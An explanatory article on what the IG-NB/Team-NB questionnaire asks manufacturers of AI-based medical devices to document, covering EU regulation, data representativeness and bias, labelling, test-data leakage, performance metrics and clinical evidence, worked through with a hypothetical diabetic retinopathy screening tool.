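# What the IG-NB questionnaire on AI in medical devices asks manufacturers to document

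## What is the questionnaire, and what force does it have?

The IG-NB questionnaire on artificial intelligence in medical devices is a list of some 190 questions about how a company builds, tests and monitors a medical device that contains AI. It comes from Germany's notified bodies, the organisations that examine riskier medical devices before anyone may sell them in the European Union. Since November 2024 their alliance, IG-NB, has issued it jointly with Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. Manufacturers can use it to prepare their evidence before they apply for certification. It is not law, and no manufacturer has to follow it. It is influential largely because the organisations behind it will later examine the evidence.

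### Why most medical software needs a notified body

Before a manufacturer can put the CE mark on a medical device and sell it throughout the European Union, it must show that the device meets the legal requirements. This procedure is called a conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the MDR, sets the requirements for medical devices in general, and Regulation 2017/746, the IVDR, sets them for tests on samples such as blood or tissue. For most devices in the lowest risk class, the manufacturer does the assessment alone and declares the result. For higher classes, it needs a notified body, usually a private testing and certification company that a member state has designated for the task.

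Software is seldom in the lowest class. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is at least class IIa, the lowest class in which manufacturers must involve a notified body. It is in class IIb if such a decision could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also at least class IIa. The class depends on what doctors or patients do with the information, not on whether the software uses a neural network or hand-written rules.

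The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reads the technical documentation, the file of evidence that the manufacturer keeps on the device. For class IIa and much of class IIb, it reads the files for a representative sample of the manufacturer's devices. It does not normally retest the device. Under Annex II of the MDR, the file includes a description of the device and its intended use (the medical purpose, patients, users and setting for which the manufacturer says the device is meant), the instructions for use, design information, risk management records, and the results of verification and validation. The manufacturer must also show how the device meets each applicable general safety and performance requirement in Annex I.

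The MDR has no provisions specific to machine learning. Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, but does not define what that means for a model whose behaviour comes from data. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), the current edition of the questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB acknowledge that conformity is harder to demonstrate for such models than for software with explicit, deterministic algorithms. They offer the questions as guidance for these models.

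### From a German list to a European one

IG-NB stands for Interessengemeinschaft der Benannten Stellen für Medizinprodukte in Deutschland, the alliance of German notified bodies for medical devices. Team-NB is its European counterpart. Team-NB's aims include high standards of conformity assessment and harmonised application of the MDR and IVDR, according to its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

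IG-NB released the first public version of the questionnaire, numbered Version 2, on 6 November 2020, and another edition in June 2022. The last version it issued alone was Version 5.1. The two associations adopted the joint version that replaced it on 14 November 2024 and restarted the numbering at Version 1, so a "Version 4" or "Version 5" is an older document.

The preface to the joint version links the questionnaire to an August 2022 request from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), where the member states' authorities coordinate device law. Notified bodies were short of capacity, and the MDCG wanted them to write common guidance to help manufacturers at the application stage. IG-NB had already been publishing its questionnaire for almost two years, so the request cannot be its origin, but it gave the existing German document an official purpose.

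### What kind of requirements it sets

Team-NB and IG-NB start from the premise that an AI device can be safe only if every process in its life cycle is sound, so they set requirements for the manufacturer's processes and none for the product as such. They name eleven kinds of procedure or plan that the answers will normally affect, including risk management, data management, configuration management, supplier control and customer communication. The questions cover the device's life cycle from intended use through data, model development and release to withdrawal from the market.

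The questionnaire therefore sets no numerical pass marks, such as a minimum accuracy, a minimum number of patients or a maximum difference between groups. The manufacturer has to derive such figures from the intended use and the state of the art, and justify them. A single threshold for all devices would make little sense, since a missed case does far more harm in some uses than in others. But this leaves a good deal to the individual reviewer, and two companies with similar products could both be certified with different thresholds. The associations call certification a "case-by-case decision". They come closest to a general verdict on models that keep learning in use, which notified bodies do not currently regard as certifiable unless the manufacturer keeps the device within the scope of its validation.

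The opening questions concern the organisation. They ask whether the manufacturer has listed every role that involves AI, directly or indirectly, and the skills each role needs, and whether its education and training records show that the people in those roles have those skills. If the manufacturer buys in expertise, they also ask whether it does so under its rules for outsourced processes. Where a software contractor or a contract research organisation does part of the work, the relevant chapters apply to that work too, and the manufacturer should document the division of responsibilities when it applies.

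Most questions come with references to clauses of law or standards, and one on record-keeping shows how these work. The associations ask whether the manufacturer has set retention periods for the data sets and other information behind the model, and whether it protects them against loss. Beneath the question stand three references:

- MDR, Article 10(8) and Annex II, section 3
- IVDR, Article 10(7) and Annex II, section 8
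- EN ISO 13485, the standard for quality management in the device industry, clauses 4.2.4 and 4.2.5

Article 10(8) requires the manufacturer to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for at least ten years after the last device has gone on the market, or fifteen for implants. The article does not mention training data, but the notified bodies interpret its general duty to keep evidence as covering that data too. Their interpretation is sensible, because nobody can investigate a faulty model years later without the data.

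### How much weight a question carries

The preface states that the document makes "no claim to completeness or mandatory application" and describes the questions as best practice from the authors' point of view. How binding a question is therefore depends on the source it is based on. An article of the MDR binds everyone. A harmonised standard, whose reference the European Commission has published in the Official Journal, is voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Following other standards or technical reports does not create this presumption. Many of the AI standards in the list cover all industries, and Team-NB and IG-NB call these applicable only to a limited extent. A few were still drafts in 2024.

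Fourteen questions have no reference, only a slash in its place. Five of them are among the eight questions on labelling, which means attaching the correct answer to each example in the data. These five include whether the manufacturer has derived the labels from the intended use, and how many people assign them and with what training. The other three labelling questions rely at least in part on BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying the medical risk management standard to machine learning. Another five of the fourteen are questions 7 to 11 in section 6.4.3, on evaluating the model, which deal with interpretability and explanation. None of the eleven questions in that section cites the MDR, the IVDR or a standard written for medical devices.

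A notified body that objected to a manufacturer's answer on one of these points would need a legal basis outside the questionnaire. For labelling, that should not be hard to find. The law requires proof of performance, and a model's accuracy is normally measured against the labels, so the performance figures prove little if the labels are unreliable. The legal basis for the explainability questions is weaker. Four of the five ask only whether the manufacturer *considers* a technique, such as showing which features drove a particular decision, and a reasoned "no" would seem to answer them. Question 7 goes further and asks the manufacturer to justify its final choice of model and explain why it did not use a simpler, more interpretable one.

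The joint version shows signs of hasty editing. Questions 2 and 3 of the same section are almost identical, and a stray sentence appears in a chapter heading. The questionnaire is therefore more dependable as a guide to what reviewers look for than as a text for word-by-word legal interpretation. Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency, used it in this practical way as the basis for a guide for small firms.

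### The AI Act is still missing

The joint version covers only the MDR and IVDR. It takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It leaves the Act's specific requirements to "a comprehensive revision which is to follow" and states that they overlap considerably with existing rules. In June 2026, the web page on which Team-NB (2024) published the questionnaire still offered Version 1 and described the revision as forthcoming.

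Manufacturers will need that revision, or something like it. The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk when device law requires a notified body to assess the device. Rule 11 makes this a requirement for most diagnostic software, so most AI diagnostic software falls under the Act's strictest rules for permitted systems. Providers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among others. Both laws can apply to one device, as the MDCG (2025) explains, and the same notified body may assess compliance with both together.

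These duties were to bind medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed this amending law in November 2025 because standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. It entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only the high-risk duties. Most of the Act's separate transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

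One more year may not be enough. After Parliament and Council reached their deal, Team-NB argued that medical notified bodies might need a new designation under the AI Act, and that states might not be able to start designating them until early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess all the affected devices. The Omnibus partly addresses this problem. White & Case note that certain bodies already designated under product law may assess high-risk AI for a transitional period while they wait for the new designation. The transitional period does not address the late standards, which Team-NB expects to make each assessment more complex.

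### Which law should come first

During the negotiations on the Omnibus, Parliament wanted to handle the AI requirements for medical devices inside the MDR and IVDR. The Council wanted the AI Act and the device regulations to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. Parliament and Council also agreed on a way to reduce duplication. A new Article 2(13), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on specific AI Act duties where device law already gives equal or better protection. It requires the Commission to adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027.

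On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR and IVDR. The same proposal would amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Medical devices are currently in Section A of that annex, where the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The proposal would move them to Section B, where those duties apply to a product only through the law for its sector. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), device rules would then become the primary framework.

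MedTech Europe argues in favour in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, written to support Parliament's similar position on the Omnibus. It says that human oversight, data governance and the other safeguards would remain, and that the specialised notified bodies that already examine medical devices would check them in a single procedure. Health Action International disagrees in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), also written about the Omnibus. It contends that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning, and it does not think that copying the Act's requirements into device law would close the gap.

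The two sides differ mainly over whether the transfer would be complete and on time. Team-NB see no difference for developers, since the requirements would have reappeared among the general safety and performance requirements of the MDR and IVDR. That is true once someone has written them there, but until then Section A offers a guarantee that Section B does not. The critics have the better argument on this point. The industry's complaint about duplicated work is also fair, though the new Article 2(13) could address much of it without moving devices.

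The proposal is not yet law. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* announced a vote in Parliament for December. By 3 December the public health committee had adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. Parliament has an equal say with the Council, which only months earlier had insisted on keeping the two sets of rules in parallel.

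## What must a manufacturer document about intended use, risk and data?

The questions on product development start with the intended use because almost every later answer depends on it. Until the manufacturer has settled who the device is for, nobody can judge whether there are enough data or whether they come from the right patients. A hypothetical manufacturer, for example, makes software that flags diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It has collected 10,000 photographs of 4,000 patients from eye clinics and wants to sell the software to family doctors.

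### Purpose, patients, users and setting

Team-NB and IG-NB ask for the medical purpose (diagnosis, therapy, monitoring or prediction) and for the parts of the intended use that the AI performs. For the invented device, the manufacturer could write that the software picks out adults with diabetes who should see an eye specialist, that the AI only sorts photographs into "refer" and "do not refer", and that the doctor decides. "Detects diabetic eye disease" would be too vague. The manufacturer should also specify the learning objective, such as classification (sorting cases into categories). These questions guard against a model that solves a slightly different problem from the doctor's. For example, a model that learned to spot the faintest diabetic changes would refer many people who do not yet need a specialist.

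The patient description should cover indications, contraindications and associated diseases. The hypothetical manufacturer would have to decide whether its software is suitable for children and for people whose cataracts blur the photograph. If it doesn't specify this, doctors will use the software on types of patients whose images it has never processed.

For users, the list includes medical training, technical knowledge, language skills, physical limitations and the level of human oversight. For the setting, it includes stress, shift work and frequently changing colleagues. These factors affect how readily people notice a wrong result. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), a software vendor's summary of American guidance, lists a heavy workload and low confidence in one's own ability among the causes of overtrust. A busy family doctor who seldom examines retinas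 fits both descriptions. If lay people will use the device, the manufacturer also needs evidence that it works when they use it.

### Risks that the AI adds

Manufacturers should list the alternatives to AI and assess their benefit, safety and performance. They should also show that the clinical benefit outweighs any risk the AI adds compared with conventional methods for the same intended use. Team-NB and IG-NB base both questions on the first requirement in Annex I of the MDR, that a device's risks be acceptable when weighed against its benefits. The comparison helps prevent the use of machine learning where a simpler method works as well.

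The obvious alternative to the invented device is a trained person who reads every photograph. A convincing comparison would test both on the same patients and count missed cases, unnecessary referrals and days until the result. If the software missed more disease than the human readers, the manufacturer might still argue that the software reaches patients whom nobody screens today. The manufacturer would then need evidence about those patients, because the benefit would come from access rather than accuracy.

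The notified bodies also want a list of the risks specific to AI. Many of their data questions refer to *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), a guide by BSI, the British standards body, and AAMI, an American association for medical instrumentation. The guide adds no requirements to ISO 14971, the risk management standard. BSI and AAMI warn that manufacturers may overlook hazards because they lack experience with similar products. They cite a program that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies. The wolf photographs often had snow in the background, and the program learned to recognise the snow.

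In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), an international specification that covers the same ground, risk management for machine learning in medical devices. It excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the specification builds on the American edition of the BSI and AAMI guide and has a much fuller table of hazards. But NSF also finds that it lists problems such as sample size and the reliability of labels without explaining how to measure them, so manufacturers still have to get their statistical methods elsewhere.

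Several other questions cover use outside the intended limits, whether by other users, on other patients, in another environment, or with inputs that do not meet the specification. Software can perform worse under such conditions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that a retinopathy algorithm found 87% of diseased patients in its validation, but 60% to 80% in public health settings in northern India. At worst, it correctly cleared only 14% of those without the disease there. This was partly because routine screening used cameras that work without dilating the pupil, and their images were poorer than those in the validation. The invented manufacturer faces the same risk, because its photographs come from eye clinics and its customers are family doctors. It could restrict the software to certain cameras, reject poor photographs automatically, or collect new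 data in family practices. Collecting new data would be the most expensive option, but it is the only one that would show how well the software works in those practices.

Other risks are easier to miss. If a device contains several models, one can corrupt the results of another. A model that filters out blurred photographs, for instance, might also discard photographs of the most diseased eyes. The manufacturer should also consider what happens when the system is unavailable, and assess whether predictions change the outcomes they predict, which is known as performative prediction. For example, if a model predicts who will lose their sight and doctors treat those patients early, many will keep their sight. Correct warnings then look like false alarms in the later data, and a model retrained on that data would learn to underestimate the danger. Team-NB and IG-NB suggest mapping the causes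 in a diagram and, if necessary, observing a control group that the predictions do not affect.

### Enough data from the right patients

The manufacturer should state how many records it has and justify why this number suffices. For many purposes the number of patients matters more than the number of photographs, and for measuring missed disease the number of diseased patients matters most. Suppose the invented manufacturer reserves 600 patients for the final test, 120 of them have the disease, and the software detects it in 108. The detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 95%. If only 12 of the 120 are under 40, one missed patient changes the result for that age group by about eight percentage points. A calculation like this shows whether the number of records suffices far better than a large total does. For the training data, the manufacturer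 can show that adding more patients no longer improves the model much.

The manufacturer should also describe every data source, such as the clinics and the devices they used. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), a data management specification newer than the questionnaire, helps show what a full answer contains. It requires manufacturers to derive their data requirements from the intended use, set and justify acceptance criteria for the data, and analyse how well the data cover the claimed patients and the environment of use. It uses the term "data of unknown provenance" for data whose collection nobody adequately recorded, such as a folder of retinal photographs from the internet with no dates or camera types.

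Inclusion and exclusion criteria can be clinical, such as admitting only adults with diabetes, or technical, such as setting a minimum resolution. The manufacturer should also describe how it ensures that unsuitable records are excluded. Strict criteria produce cleaner data, which can mislead. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, which describes a new eye dataset, warns that highly curated collections often lack the range of severity and image quality that doctors meet in practice. If the invented manufacturer excluded every blurred photograph before testing, its results would apply only to sharp ones, and it would have to build the same restriction into the product or its instructions.

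The manufacturer should also document descriptive statistics, such as the distribution of age, sex and disease severity, and justify why the data represent the target population. Where appropriate, it should compare its data with scientific publications, registries and figures from "the Federal Statistical Office". This German office appears in the European document because it was carried over from the original list. For a device sold across the EU, German figures alone would be a weak comparison.

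### Bias in the data

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias as a systematic difference in how some people, groups or objects are treated compared with others. Data bias means properties of the data that, if not addressed, make a system work better for some groups than for others. One source of data bias is the convenience sample, data that developers choose because they are easy to get. The invented manufacturer has a convenience sample from eye clinics, where patients have usually been referred and so probably have more advanced disease than a family doctor's patients.

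Team-NB and IG-NB ask about bias in two sets of questions. Those on users and setting cover risks from unbalanced datasets, from bias in the model, and from demographic, anatomical and physiological differences between patients. Those on data collection cover whether each patient group is large enough, which factors could bias the validation and test data, and how the type and place of collection affect the data. ISO/IEC trace data bias to labels, unrepresentative sampling, missing features and data processing, among other sources, and caution that looking for one source is unlikely to reveal the others. An adequate answer therefore examines each of these sources in the manufacturer's own data rather than stating generally that the data are "diverse".

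*State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such problems are in public data. It reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans, with 47,049 scans in total. About 75% came from North America and Europe. For the 22 collections with at least 100 public cases, three reviewers independently rated the risk of seven kinds of bias as low, moderate or high, and a fourth settled disagreements with a radiologist's help. The risk of racial bias was high in 16 of the 22, for example because all patients belonged to one racial group. The risk of selection bias was high in 15, typically because the comparison cases were all healthy or lacked many of the conditions that doctors must tell apart from the disease.

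These ratings are based on published documentation. Danaei and colleagues did not test any models, so the ratings show where a model could go wrong but not how often one does. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the reviewers' agreement was 0.82 for selection bias but only 0.20 for bias from the period of collection. The findings on selection bias are therefore more dependable. Even so, a manufacturer that builds on such a collection would struggle to justify it as representative of patients across Europe.

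Eye data have similar gaps. *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience in convolution neural network* notes that well-known retinopathy collections each come mostly from one country, such as the United States, India or France. Fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets contain patient characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*. If the invented manufacturer added a dataset without these characteristics to its own, it could not answer the question about patient groups for that part of its data. The literature would also be of limited help. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of studies in highly cited journals from 2020 to 2023 reported patients' sex or gender, and 35.8% reported their race, ethnicity or ancestry.

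Balanced data do not guarantee a fair model, so the manufacturer must still measure performance separately for each group.

### Who decides the right answer?

Faulty labels harm both training and testing. If labelers consistently miss a certain kind of retinal bleeding, the model will learn to miss it too, and the test will score those misses as correct.

The labels should follow from the intended use. The hypothetical device decides who needs a specialist, so each photograph needs the label "refer" or "do not refer", with written criteria for borderline cases. A clinic's billing codes would be a less suitable source of labels, though a cheaper one, because they record what the clinic charged for, which may differ from what the photograph shows. The manufacturer should specify how many people label the data, what training and competence they need, how it checks that competence, and how it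 evaluates the training. It should also monitor whether labellers remain "capable and willing to perform", because someone who grades hundreds of photographs a day gets tired.

Finally, the manufacturer needs a systematic way to review the labels. ISO/IEC recommend checks on samples. For a low-risk rating on labelling, Danaei and colleagues expected at least two human reviewers and complete validation by experts. The invented manufacturer could have two ophthalmologists grade every photograph independently and let a third decide when they disagree. It should report how often the first two disagreed. Frequent disagreement would mean that the ground truth, the reference answer for the test, is uncertain, which limits how accurate any model can be shown to be.

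### Preparing the data and protecting patients

Before training, developers convert, scale and clean the data. Mistakes at this stage are hard to see later because the model still produces plausible results. Team-NB and IG-NB therefore ask for a written procedure that describes each step, the checks on intermediate results, and how the manufacturer controls changes. The procedure should cover differences in units and measurement methods, and columns that share a name. Suppose the invented device also used HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Some laboratories report it as a percentage and others in millimoles per mole, and 7% is equivalent to 53 mmol/mol. A program that mixed the two units would treat ordinary patients as extreme cases.

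The manufacturer also needs a justified rule for handling missing values and outliers. Deleting incomplete records can bias the data, because the patients with missing results may be those who skip check-ups, and their disease may be worse. Greenlight Guru's summary of the American guidance lists incomplete data and badly handled outliers among the main data risks, along with data that are incorrect, inconsistent between sources, subjective, or unlike those the device will meet in use. The manufacturer should also keep the datasets and the processing software under version control, so that it can trace each model to the data that produced it.

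The manufacturer should anonymise or pseudonymise the data before training and testing. Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of the name, and someone who holds the key can still trace the patient. Anonymous data protect patients better because nobody can trace a patient from them, but they have a practical drawback. If the clinics removed all patient numbers from the invented manufacturer's photographs, the company could no longer tell which ones show the same person, which it needs to know to separate its data properly.

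The notified bodies ask whether the manufacturer has a procedure for withdrawn consent, but do not prescribe one. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to remove the patient's photographs from future versions only or to retrain the current model, and what to do about test results that depended on them. Deleting the photographs also conflicts with the duty to keep evidence for years. The references under this question are to clauses on document and record control, not to the GDPR. An adequate procedure would state who decides, how the manufacturer finds the patient's data, and which record of the old test it keeps.

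### Keeping the test data separate

Developers use training data to fit the model, validation data to tune it and choose between versions, and test data to measure the finished model's performance once. The word "validation" causes confusion because in device law it means showing that the finished product fulfils its intended use. The IEC avoids this by calling validation data "tuning data".

Team-NB and IG-NB ask the manufacturer to assess the risks of splitting the data into training, validation and test sets, justify the proportions and document the stratification, which gives each set a similar mix of, for example, disease grades and clinics. Without stratification, most of the few severe cases could end up in the training data by chance, leaving too few in the test data to measure how well the model handles them. Team-NB and IG-NB also ask how the manufacturer ensures that test data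 have "not been used in both training and validating the model". They presumably mean that test data should be used for neither, since either use would make the test result too favourable, but the wording literally rules out only use for both.

Suppose that half of the 4,000 patients in the invented dataset contributed two photographs and half contributed three. If the manufacturer randomly assigns 70% of the photographs to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing, about 1,240 of the 1,500 test photographs will show a patient who also appears in the training data. The model can then recognise features of the person, such as the pattern of blood vessels, so the test partly measures how well it has memorised the training patients. If the manufacturer instead assigns whole patients, 2,800 to training, 600 to validation and 600 to testing, no patient appears in more than one set.

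*Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) compared splitting by image with splitting by patient on three public collections of optical coherence tomography, which images tissue in thin cross-sections. Splitting by image raised the measured accuracy by roughly 5 to 30 percentage points. In one collection of retinal scans, accuracy was 90% with a split by image and 60% with a split by patient. An earlier version of another popular collection came already divided, with a 92% overlap between training and test data. The inflation for the invented device would probably be smaller, because a person's left and right eyes differ more than neighbouring cross-sections, which are nearly identical. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test with a split by patient to know how much smaller.

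The mistake is still common. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed a split by patient. Public collections can also share cases. Danaei and colleagues found that 51% of the cases in the 45 collections they studied were reused. In one collection, CT-ORG, 94% of the cases came from another, LiTS, so a company that trained on LiTS and tested on CT-ORG would be testing mostly on patients from its training data.

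A good answer to the separation question would list the patient codes in each part and show a check that no code appears in more than one part. It would also include a search for duplicate images, since one person may have different codes at two clinics. Tampu and colleagues describe subtler ways the separation can fail. Developers may tune the model to its test results, calculate the average brightness for scaling from all the images together, or put altered copies of one image into both parts. In the final draft of its new specification, ISO (2026) adds that the manufacturer should set the device's acceptance criteria at the start, because test results could otherwise influence them.

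Splitting by patient does not prevent label leakage, a different fault that occurs when the input contains information that gives away the answer and would be missing in real use. In the invented dataset, a specialist might have drawn small arrows next to the damage in some photographs. The model could learn to look for arrows. It would then do very well in the test, where the diseased eyes also have arrows, but fail at the family doctor's, where the photographs are unmarked. Team-NB and IG-NB expect the manufacturer to investigate this possibility and rule it out. The manufacturer can inspect the images, file names and accompanying data for such clues, remove them, and test again. It should also try the model on photographs from a clinic that supplied none of the training data, where such clues are less likely to recur.

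## How must a manufacturer show that the model performs, can be explained and resists attack?

The manufacturer needs criteria for judging how well the finished model works on separate test data. Team-NB and IG-NB expect it to consider the intended use, the state of the art and available benchmarks when setting these criteria. They mention accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value for models that sort cases into categories, and the mean absolute error and mean square error for models that estimate a quantity.

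### What the test figures mean

In the invented manufacturer's final test, 120 of the 600 patients have eye disease that needs a specialist ("ill" below) and 480 do not ("healthy"). A confusion table sorts them by their true condition and the software's output:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Healthy | 48 | 432 | 480 |
| Total | 156 | 444 | 600 |

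Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the software flags, here 108 of 120, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 432 of 480, also 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 108 of 156, or 69%.

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the software classifies correctly, is also 90%. It can mislead when few patients are ill. Software that never flagged anyone would classify 80% of these patients correctly but miss every case of disease. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be only 50%, which makes the failure visible.

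The positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. One in five test patients is ill. Suppose that only one in twenty of the family doctors' patients is ill. Among 1,000 of them, the software would flag 45 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. The positive predictive value would fall to 32%, although the model had not changed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports one study in which a real device, AEYE-DS, had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%, but a positive predictive value of only 60%, because just 12.3% of the participants had the disease. A manufacturer that reports a positive predictive value should therefore also report how many of its test patients were ill.

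### How good is good enough?

Such models usually calculate a score, and the manufacturer chooses the score above which the software flags a patient. With a lower threshold, the software detects more disease but also raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on what happens to the people flagged.

In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared eight commercial systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. All eight had a CE mark or were waiting for one. Measured against the final human grade, their sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% and their positive predictive value from 17% to 47%. The most sensitive system flagged 74% of all visits.

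England's screening programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Six of the eight systems met the sensitivity threshold and two met the specificity threshold, but only one met both. Low specificity matters less in the role Rudnicka and colleagues propose for the software, which is a first filter with people grading every flagged image. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a grader's time. The invented device sends flagged patients straight to a specialist, so its manufacturer could not defend low specificity in the same way.

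A result slightly above the pass mark may also be due to chance. If the invented manufacturer required a sensitivity of 85%, its measured 90% would be above the requirement, but the confidence interval calculated earlier starts at about 83%, so the test does not rule out a true value below 85%. In the AEYE-DS study, the goals were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and the lower end of each confidence interval was above its goal.

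The Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA requires a precise statistical definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that area of use (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*). Team-NB and IG-NB ask for less. They want the manufacturer to assess whether its confidence intervals are valid for different input data, and they cite no law or standard for this. The Austrian method is a better basis for a manufacturer's answer because it considers the minimum performance, the patients and the statistical uncertainty together.

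### Weak spots behind a good average

The manufacturer should also report its results separately for different features, where applicable. Suppose that 30 of the 120 ill patients in the invented test were photographed with one type of camera. The software finds only 21, or 70%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%. For all other cameras it finds 87 of 90, or 97%, with an interval of about 91% to 99%. This gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it isn't visible in the overall sensitivity of 90%.

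*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) reports that several approved eye devices performed differently with different cameras. In the United States, the intended use statements of such devices list the cameras that customers may use, whereas European ones do not. If the invented manufacturer retrained its model on more photographs from the camera with the weak results, it would need new test patients, because results from the old ones had guided the retraining.

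Reliable subgroup results require far more data than most companies have. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they needed 200,000 visits to compare detection of the rarest and most serious disease across three ethnic groups as precisely as they wanted. For severe disease, each system's sensitivity typically differed by less than two percentage points between groups, and by up to seven among older patients. False alarm rates varied much more. Among people with no visible retinopathy, a single system's rate could differ by up to 44 points between groups. A small manufacturer cannot run a study this large before release, but it can state which groups it has too little data to judge.

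Team-NB and IG-NB also want the manufacturer to examine the cases that the model predicted particularly well or badly, and to determine the boundaries of safe operation. They suggest analysing worst cases and inputs outside the accepted range. The invented manufacturer might discover that most of the missed patients had blurred photographs. If it then made the software reject such photographs, it should report how many are rejected, because a device can achieve excellent sensitivity by rejecting difficult cases. AEYE-DS analysed 99% of images in the study above.

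### Results that others can reproduce

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in other patients. The usual sign is that it performs much better on the training data than on the validation data. Developers can counter overfitting by using more data, choosing a simpler model or stopping the training earlier. The manufacturer should document what it did. It should also compare several models and training settings, which Team-NB and IG-NB consider necessary to get the best ratio of benefit to risk under ISO 14971.

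The manufacturer must be able to reproduce its test results. Besides the stored datasets, it needs the exact model, the training code, the settings, the software libraries and a record of which data it used for what.

Many developers start from a pretrained model, one that someone else has already trained on other data. The manufacturer should show why this earlier training suits the task. If the invented device were built on a network trained on everyday photographs, a comparison with a network trained only on retinal images would be good evidence. Pretraining on public eye images would raise another problem, because some of those images might come from test patients. If the manufacturer converts the finished model to run on a tablet, it has to plan which tests to repeat and has to check the response time on that tablet.

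### From accurate output to benefit for patients

Finding eye disease can save a patient's sight only if the patient then gets an appointment, keeps it and receives treatment. In the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer assesses clinical data to show that the device is safe and delivers the promised benefit. Team-NB and IG-NB want evidence that this benefit matches the state of the art, and a scientific justification for applying data from one patient group to another. They do not require a new study of every device, but the manufacturer must justify its decision whether to run one.

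For the invented device, a useful study would take place in family practices and count how many flagged patients see a specialist within three months. Ong and colleagues cite a precedent, a randomised trial of the retinal system IDx-DR in which more patients kept their follow-up appointments than after a traditional referral.

In usability testing, the manufacturer should assess whether users understand the instructions and the results, and whether they "blindly trust the product or check the results". For example, it could show doctors photographs with the software's outputs, some of them deliberately wrong, and count how many errors the doctors correct.

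In the invented case, such a test might show that family doctors who seldom examine retinas cannot spot an error even when they look for one. The manufacturer could then not count the statement in the intended use that "the doctor decides" as a strong safeguard in its risk file. It would have to rely on higher sensitivity, or have a specialist check a sample of the patients whom the software does not flag.

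### How much evidence do manufacturers publish?

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed 173 AI products with a CE mark. They found peer-reviewed papers on 66% of them, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% of the products had evidence beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as whether the product changed diagnoses, treatment, patients' health or costs, up from 18% in 2020. Of the 421 papers added since the earlier review, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data. The search ended in March 2023, so it missed two large later studies of breast cancer screening.

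Published evidence is similarly limited in other fields. Ong and colleagues identified 36 approved AI devices for eye images, 35 of them approved in the EU. Seven had no published evidence. The others had 131 studies between them, but the software's output affected patients' care in only 11, and only one of those was a randomised trial. In pathology, 42% of 26 approved products had a published test on outside data, according to *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*.

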